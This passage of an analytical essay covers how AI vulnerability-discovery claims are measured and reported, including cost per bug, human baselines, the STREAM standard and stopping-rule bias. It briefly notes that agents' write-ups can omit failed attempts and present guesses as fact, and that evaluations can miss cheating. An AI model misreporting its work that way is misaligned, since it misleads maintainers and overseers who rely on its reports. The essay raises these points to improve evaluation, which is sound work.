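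Forescout's account of the test describes the earlier work only as manual analysis, without giving the number of analysts, their hours, or which parts of the code they read. These details matter because the flaw involves both C code and shell scripts, and an analyst looking for memory errors in the C code could easily have missed it.

The models' own results also show that one miss proves little. Each of the eight models had five runs, and only one of the 40 runs, by Opus 4.6, found the new flaw. One success in five runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. Only four of the 40 runs rediscovered a buffer overflow that Forescout's staff had found by hand. The staff had also found easier vulnerabilities, some of which Forescout removed from the code to make the test harder. The staff may still have outperformed the models on this program.

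### From nine months to 90 hours

In November 2026, Forescout published a larger comparison, which Infosecurity Magazine covered under the headline *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours*. A system built around Claude models searched ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Forescout's team confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them new.

According to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026), the 90 hours consist of about ten hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of validation. The nine months are Forescout's figure for manual code analysis in Project Memoria, its investigation in 2020 and 2021.

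Months and hours are hard to compare without knowing the number of people. One person working full-time for nine months works about 1,500 hours, or about 17 times 90 hours. With three people, the ratio would be 50. Counting every hour in the nine months, instead of only working hours, would give a ratio of 73.

The two projects also did different work. Project Memoria covered 14 stacks and the new study covered ten, with seven in common. Forescout's *Project Memoria* reports 97 vulnerabilities from five phases of research, some involving outside partners. Forescout's *AMNESIA:33* describes the aim as understanding the common mistakes behind such vulnerabilities, which is a broader task than finding as many as possible. The work was not entirely manual, since one phase produced code queries that partly automated the search for a type of bug.

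The new system also benefited from the old project, because Forescout's researchers used records of earlier investigations to write 32 scanning rules for it. The 90 hours exclude the time they spent on the rules, the test environments and the agents' instructions. Even so, the system rediscovered only 33 of the 82 known vulnerabilities that Forescout used for comparison, a recall of 40%, so it did not do the same job in less time.

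The 66 new vulnerabilities are still an impressive result for 80 hours of checking, especially in software that Forescout had mostly studied before. A fairer baseline would be a group of experts given the same 80 hours to check the three stacks that were not part of Project Memoria, and allowed to use ordinary scanners but no AI.

Infosecurity Magazine repeats Forescout's claim of $2.58 per finding, which matches $935 of automated code inspection divided by 362 raw findings. Only 99 of those findings led to confirmed vulnerabilities, and tests that ran the software brought total spending on models to between $1,200 and $2,300. Adding 80 hours of validation at $150 an hour gives $13,200 to $14,300, or about $133 to $144 per confirmed vulnerability. This is more than 50 times the claimed cost per finding and excludes the cost of building the system.

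### Pricing people and agents together

Building a system can cost far more than running it. PentesterLab (2026) mentions two people who spent five months on an agent that reportedly found 126 vulnerabilities. If they worked full time, that is about 1,600 hours. At $150 an hour, building the agent would have cost $240,000, or about $1,900 per vulnerability.

Adding set-up and other human work to the earlier formula gives

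cost per validated bug = (S/n + M + w × h) / V

As before, *M* is the model cost and *V* is the number of real vulnerabilities, but here both are for one program. *S* is the cost of setting up the system, and *n* is the number of programs it will search. People spend *h* hours on each program at an hourly wage of *w*, whether they are searching, supervising or checking.

The invented example below compares three ways to search one program.

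| | Expert alone | Agent alone, then checked | Expert using an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Human work at $150 an hour | $12,000 | $10,500 | $9,000 |
| Model cost | $0 | $2,000 for 100 runs | $600 |
| Setting up the system | $0 | $30,000 for 200 hours | $0 |
| Real vulnerabilities found | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Cost per vulnerability, if used on one program | $2,000 | $5,310 | $1,370 |
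| Cost per vulnerability, if used on 20 programs | $2,000 | $1,750 | $1,370 |

A company selling the agent could advertise $250 per vulnerability by counting only the model cost. With human work included, the agent becomes cheaper than the expert working alone once it has searched nine programs. If checking took longer, so that the agent needed 100 hours of human work per program instead of 70, it would cost $2,125 per vulnerability even with free set-up, and would never become cheaper than the expert.

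### Who did the searching

In this example, the agent searches alone, although people built it and check its reports. An expert using an agent chooses what to look at and changes direction in response to what the agent finds. Heelan's experiment with o3 was closer to this, since he picked the code and the type of bug. So was Forescout's work on TCP/IP stacks, where researchers could step in and guide the tests.

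Announcements often credit such joint work to the AI. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a tool at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, that found more than 100 serious flaws in two days. A person reviews the tool's plan before each search, consultants wrote the rules it uses to judge findings, and consultants reproduce every finding it confirms. To estimate the human effort in those two days, readers would need to know how many consultants were involved and how many hours they worked.

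The security startup Calif is more open about the division of labor and calls an expert working with AI a "centaur hacker". According to Mint's *How did a Gujarat engineer use AI to exploit Java*, a Calif researcher found a Java flaw in about an hour with AI assistance. A colleague, Jenish Rakholiya, then spent three or four days on a more reliable exploit, which could have taken him several weeks or a month without AI. That baseline is an estimate, and it covers developing the exploit, not finding the flaw.

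An experiment could measure what AI adds by randomly assigning experts to search the same program with or without AI. It would need more people than the ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study, who averaged 6.9 valid findings with a standard deviation of 3.6. If results varied as much in the new experiment, each group would need nearly 20 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. At $2,000 each, 40 people would cost $80,000. Running the same agent repeatedly without an expert would then show how much of the joint result it could have achieved alone.

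## A reporting standard applied to vulnerability discovery

Most of the details missing from the cases so far would fit on a page or two. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard with the checklist for human baselines, shows what those pages could look like.

The standard, published in August 2025, lists 28 things that a developer should disclose about tests of chemical and biological risks. For each item, a minimum disclosure earns half a point and a fuller one earns a whole point. The points are for disclosure only, so a badly designed test can get full marks if its developer describes it completely. Everything also has to be in one document, so Anthropic's technical post on Mythos Preview would lose credit for the Firefox test, because the number of attempts was only in the system card.

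### What STREAM requires

These are the criteria that matter most for measuring effort.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The versions tested and their safeguards | If none was the released version, an estimate of how its abilities differ |
| Safeguards | Those active in each test, and any attempts to get around them | How hard the testers tried, and how far refusals affected the results |
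| Elicitation and scaffold | Prompting, sampling method, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | The same in detail, with the prompt design process and the limits on tokens or time |
| Repeats and uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | Also the number of runs |
| Other test conditions | Results with, for example, different tools, or a statement that there are none | Summary statistics, or a reason for not running such tests |
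| Baseline | Human results and basic facts about the participants, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison | More on recruitment, motivation and uncertainty, or support for the reason given |

The standard requires the number of runs and the limits on tokens or time only for full credit. That may be reasonable for a quiz with a fixed list of questions, where a confidence interval gives readers a good idea of how far to trust the score. In a search for vulnerabilities, readers need these facts to interpret the result, yet a company could meet both minimums without revealing whether it had made ten runs or 10,000.

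STREAM also includes invented examples of excellent reporting. In one, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and then 63.7% with a higher resource limit and the best of five answers. Reporting all three scores is far more informative than reporting one, but the last step changes two things at once, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed to the gain. Testing the two changes separately and together would show this.

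### What three model reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the companies had published them before STREAM existed. All three reviewers had helped to write STREAM, but they gave each company a chance to dispute their judgments.

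Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, but no report came close to that on any single test. The best-documented tests met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 applicable criteria in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Claude report, and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Each company could therefore improve its reporting a good deal by copying the others' practices.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Missing items included full details of elicitation, sample questions, and an account of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusions. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may leave out elicitation details because those details could help attackers or competitors.

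One of their examples shows how much a small detail, such as question format, can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. Each question in OpenAI's version of the test had a single correct choice. On a harder version, in which the model must select every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The test's developers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed that advice. Still, a reader who knew about the easier format would have had a reason to doubt that the models were equal.

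Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available. Their impression was that reporting had been improving.

### Official guidance and its limits

STREAM's developers wrote that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward, but nobody seems to have published such a version. Government bodies have meanwhile produced guidance on testing that covers some of the same topics.

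UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute's researchers use. They choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of prompt development, and report what failed as well as what worked. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers both language models and AI agents, and has a section on analyzing and reporting results.

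*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, builds on that draft. It recommends recording every change to the prompts or settings, the reason for it and its effect. It also recommends developing prompts on one set of test questions and reporting results on another, and calls using the same set for both one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

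The equivalent for a bug-finding system is to tune the scaffold on some programs and report results on others. Riegler and colleagues did not do this with their small-model pipeline.

The guide also recommends two practices that take little effort. One is to record which provider ran the model, because providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or at reduced numerical precision. The other is to keep complete logs and label each run as debugging, development or final testing. NIST warns that spot checks, unlike a review of complete logs, can miss infrequent behavior such as cheating.

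The guide does not cover tests of AI agents, though the International Network expects many of its practices to apply to them. STREAM and the guide are both mainly for tests with a fixed list of questions. A search for unknown vulnerabilities has no such list, and its false reports take up people's time.

### What to add for vulnerability discovery

A report on a vulnerability search therefore needs some extra fields, and some of STREAM's fields need more detail.

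| Field | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Software version and earlier audits | Thorough earlier searches leave fewer easy bugs |
| How the code was selected | Choosing where to look can be much of the work |
| Hints | Naming a file or a type of bug makes the search much easier |
| Model version and safeguards | The version customers can use may refuse the same task |
| Scaffold and tools | Otherwise the model gets credit for the scaffold's work |
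| All runs, failed targets and total cost | The search cost and success rate depend on the failures |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at a success makes success look more likely than it is |
| Oracle | A bug that the oracle cannot detect will not count |
| False positives and duplicates | There may be many more reports than bugs |
| Triage hours | Checking reports can cost more than producing them |
| Maintainers' verdicts | The finder has an interest in counting generously |
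| The baseline's configuration and budget | Almost any system looks good beside a badly configured tool |

The stopping rule is the field that reports are most likely to leave out, and it can distort a success rate badly. Suppose that each run has a probability *p* of finding a bug, and a team stops as soon as one succeeds. If that takes *n* runs, the team has one success in *n* and will probably estimate the success rate as 1/*n*. The average of that estimate over many such searches is

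p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

For a true rate of 2%, this comes to about 8%, four times too high. Lucky searches end early and produce very high estimates, and unlucky ones cannot produce estimates low enough to balance them. If a team decides on 50 runs in advance and completes them all, its estimate will be correct on average.

Teams can avoid doubt about this by writing down the rule before they start. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering an AI evaluation's plan in advance and reporting the results.

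### One campaign, filled in

A hypothetical company wants to know whether its new model finds more vulnerabilities than its old model or a fuzzer. It gives each of the three a search budget of $1,000 per program.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software version and earlier audits | Ten C libraries that read image, audio or document files, in their latest releases; at least three years of fuzzing for each, and manual audits of two |
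| Code selection | Libraries drawn at random from a list of 60; each run gets a whole library |
| Hints | The prompt asks for memory-safety bugs but names no files |
| Model version and safeguards | The released version of the new model, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off |
| Scaffold and tools | The company's own scaffold, with a debugger and no internet access; tuned on five other libraries |
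| Runs, failed targets and cost | 50 runs per library at $20 each, for a total of 500 runs and $10,000; no accepted vulnerabilities in three libraries |
| Stopping rule | $1,000 per library, fixed before the first run |
| Oracle | AddressSanitizer |
| False positives and duplicates | 160 reports: 96 duplicates, 22 false positives caused by the agent's own test code, and 42 distinct bugs |
| Triage | 120 hours, or $18,000 at $150 an hour; reviewers did not know which system had produced a report |
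| Maintainers' verdicts | 24 vulnerabilities, 12 ordinary bugs, and 6 reports still unanswered after 90 days |
| Baseline: old model | Same scaffold, safeguards and budget; 100 runs per library at $10 each; 160 hours of triage |
| Baseline: fuzzer | For each library, four hours of a specialist's time ($600) and 8,000 CPU-hours ($400), split into ten trials; 40 hours of triage in total |

Maintainers accepted 15 of the old model's findings and nine of the fuzzer's as vulnerabilities. A vulnerability that more than one system found counts toward each one's total.

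The company can use its logs to draw a curve of accepted vulnerabilities against budget without running anything again. If *n* runs searched a library and *c*ᵢ of them found vulnerability *i*, the average number of distinct vulnerabilities in *k* of those runs per library is

V(k) = Σ [1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)]

This calculation applies the earlier estimate for repeated runs to each vulnerability and adds up the results. It assumes that an agent would behave the same way with a smaller total budget, which is reasonable here because each run is separate.

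The new model found eight of its 24 vulnerabilities in one run each, six in two runs, five in five runs and five in ten runs. According to the log, the old model, with 100 runs per library, found two vulnerabilities in one run each, three in four runs, five in ten runs and five in 20 runs. These counts give the following points on the two models' curves. The fuzzer's column is based on when it found each bug.

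| Search budget for all ten libraries | New model | Old model | Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 0 |
| $2,000 | 11.8 | 11.7 | 0 |
| $5,000 | 18.4 | 13.8 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 24 | 15 | 9 |

With $1,000, the old model is ahead because its runs cost half as much. The two are about level at $2,000, and after that the new model leads by a growing margin. The fuzzer finds nothing with the three smaller budgets because they would not cover the specialist's time.

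The curve also shows what further searching would cost. A vulnerability that turned up in only one of 50 runs had a 1 in 50 chance of turning up in the last one. The new model had eight of these, so its last round, one run on each of the ten libraries, added 8/50, or 0.16, vulnerabilities on average. That round cost $200, or $1,250 per additional vulnerability, three times the average of $417 for the whole search. The old model's last round added only 0.02 vulnerabilities for $100, or $5,000 each. The new model is therefore the better choice for someone planning to spend another $10,000.

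Including the cost of triage changes the comparison again. Each accepted vulnerability then cost about $1,170 with the new model, $2,270 with the old model and $1,780 with the fuzzer. The old model cost the most per vulnerability, although it found more than the fuzzer.

### Two headlines

The strongest headline this record supports is something like "On equal search budgets, our new model found 24 vulnerabilities in ten C libraries, against 15 for our old model and nine for a fuzzer." The three vulnerability counts come from the maintainers' verdicts, and the headline includes the kind of software and the budget constraint.

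The claim "Our AI finds zero-days for $63 each" understates the cost by a factor of more than 18. The company could get $63 by dividing $10,000 by 160 reports, but most of the reports were duplicates or false positives, and the calculation leaves out the cost of triage.

A claim that the new model finds 60% more vulnerabilities than the old one would be harder to judge. It is true of these ten libraries at this budget. Suppose the new model was ahead on five libraries and level on the other five. If the two models were equally good, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would happen about 6% of the time. If one library also accounted for four of the nine extra vulnerabilities, drawing a different ten libraries from the list of 60 could have produced a much smaller lead. The company would need to test more libraries before making a general claim, and the result might not apply at all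 to customers who use the model with its safeguards on.

When a test covers many items of unequal difficulty, simple averages can misstate the uncertainty. NIST's statistical framework, AI 800-3, often measures it more precisely. NIST demonstrated the framework on question-and-answer benchmarks, but the same kind of model could account for some libraries being harder to search than others.

### Whether disclosure would help attackers

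Publishing a complete record immediately could be dangerous. Maintainers have not replied about six of the 42 bugs in the example, and attackers would know where to look if they had the names of the affected libraries. They could also use a working prompt and scaffold to find bugs in other software.

Most of the numbers are much less risky to publish. The company could release the runs, costs, false positives and triage hours on the day of the announcement, with results for each library but without the libraries' names. It could publish the names and logs after the maintainers had released fixes. If it had also published a hash of them on the first day, readers could check that nobody had edited them since.

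If a company reports results for one unnamed browser, readers may still guess which it is, because there are only a few. The company may have to combine results for several programs into a single total, but readers then cannot tell whether the bugs were spread evenly or came from one weak program.

Delaying everything would be a poor solution, because journalists and customers form their opinion of a claim in the week they hear it, and few will return three months later to check how many runs failed.

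Companies already publish search costs when the numbers look good. Adding the failed runs and the triage would make a search look more expensive than it does in current announcements. This weakens another possible objection, that search costs tell criminals how much money they need.

### Trade secrets and outside checks

A company that has spent years on a scaffold has an understandable reason not to publish it. STREAM lets developers omit sensitive details if they disclose them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

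The value of an outside review depends on what the outsider checks. Readers would learn little from a statement that the company followed good practice. For a vulnerability search, the outsider could instead count the runs in the logs, add up the bills, and confirm that the company did not drop any programs after disappointing results. The outsider would need the original logs, since the company's summary could leave out the same failures as its announcement.

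A company can also show roughly how much its scaffold contributes, without revealing how it works, by running the same model with a public scaffold on the same budget. For example, the new model might find 24 vulnerabilities with the company's scaffold and 16 with the public one. This comparison would partly meet Zhang and colleagues' call for companies to disclose their scaffolds. If the company does not want to reveal what it pays for computing, it can report token counts instead.

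### The burden on small teams

STREAM aims to avoid creating much extra work, and in its own sample answers a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Much of the record for a vulnerability search also takes little effort to produce, because a scaffold can automatically save the model version, prompts, runs and costs. To record triage hours, reviewers only need to note their time.

Baselines can be expensive. In the example, running the old model and the fuzzer cost $20,000, and triaging their reports cost another $30,000. Few independent researchers could pay for that. The International Network leaves open what evaluators with limited resources should prioritize.

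A sensible approach would be to base the reporting requirements on the claim. A researcher who says only that an AI system found a particular bug does not need a baseline, but a company that claims its system outperforms fuzzers should run a proper test of a fuzzer for comparison.

### A short form for individual reports

For a single bug, the Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* proposes a much shorter list. The foundation supports open-source software projects, whose maintainers receive many AI-assisted reports. It recommends that such a report include the following:

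- the prompt
- the model's name and version
- the amount of context the model received
- the version of the code
- the tools the agent could use
- whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning
- the effort spent, including the number of runs and retries
- the agent's own write-up, as a summary

The Eclipse Foundation argues that the write-up is the least reliable part, because a model can write a polished account that omits failed attempts and presents guesses as facts. Maintainers could see from the prompt whether the agent had been asked to look for real, exploitable flaws or for anything that sounded alarming.

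This list is practical, and it includes effort, which many company announcements do not cover. But the blog post overstates the prompt's value by calling it "the new reproduction step". In Heelan's first test, o3 found the bug in only 8 of 100 runs with the same prompt and code. A maintainer who tried the prompt once would most likely not find the bug and might wrongly dismiss the report. An input that crashes the program every time is much better evidence, whatever prompt led to it. The foundation still considers ordinary reproduction steps useful, though no longer sufficient, and a busy maintainer should probably look at them first.

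With little extra effort, the form could be made more useful by including the number of other reports from the same search that the finder rejected and the time a person spent checking this one. For one of the rarer vulnerabilities in the invented campaign, the effort section could fit on one line: "Found in 1 of 50 runs at $20 each; no file named in the prompt; crash confirmed with AddressSanitizer; 90 minutes of human checking; 2 other reports on this library rejected."
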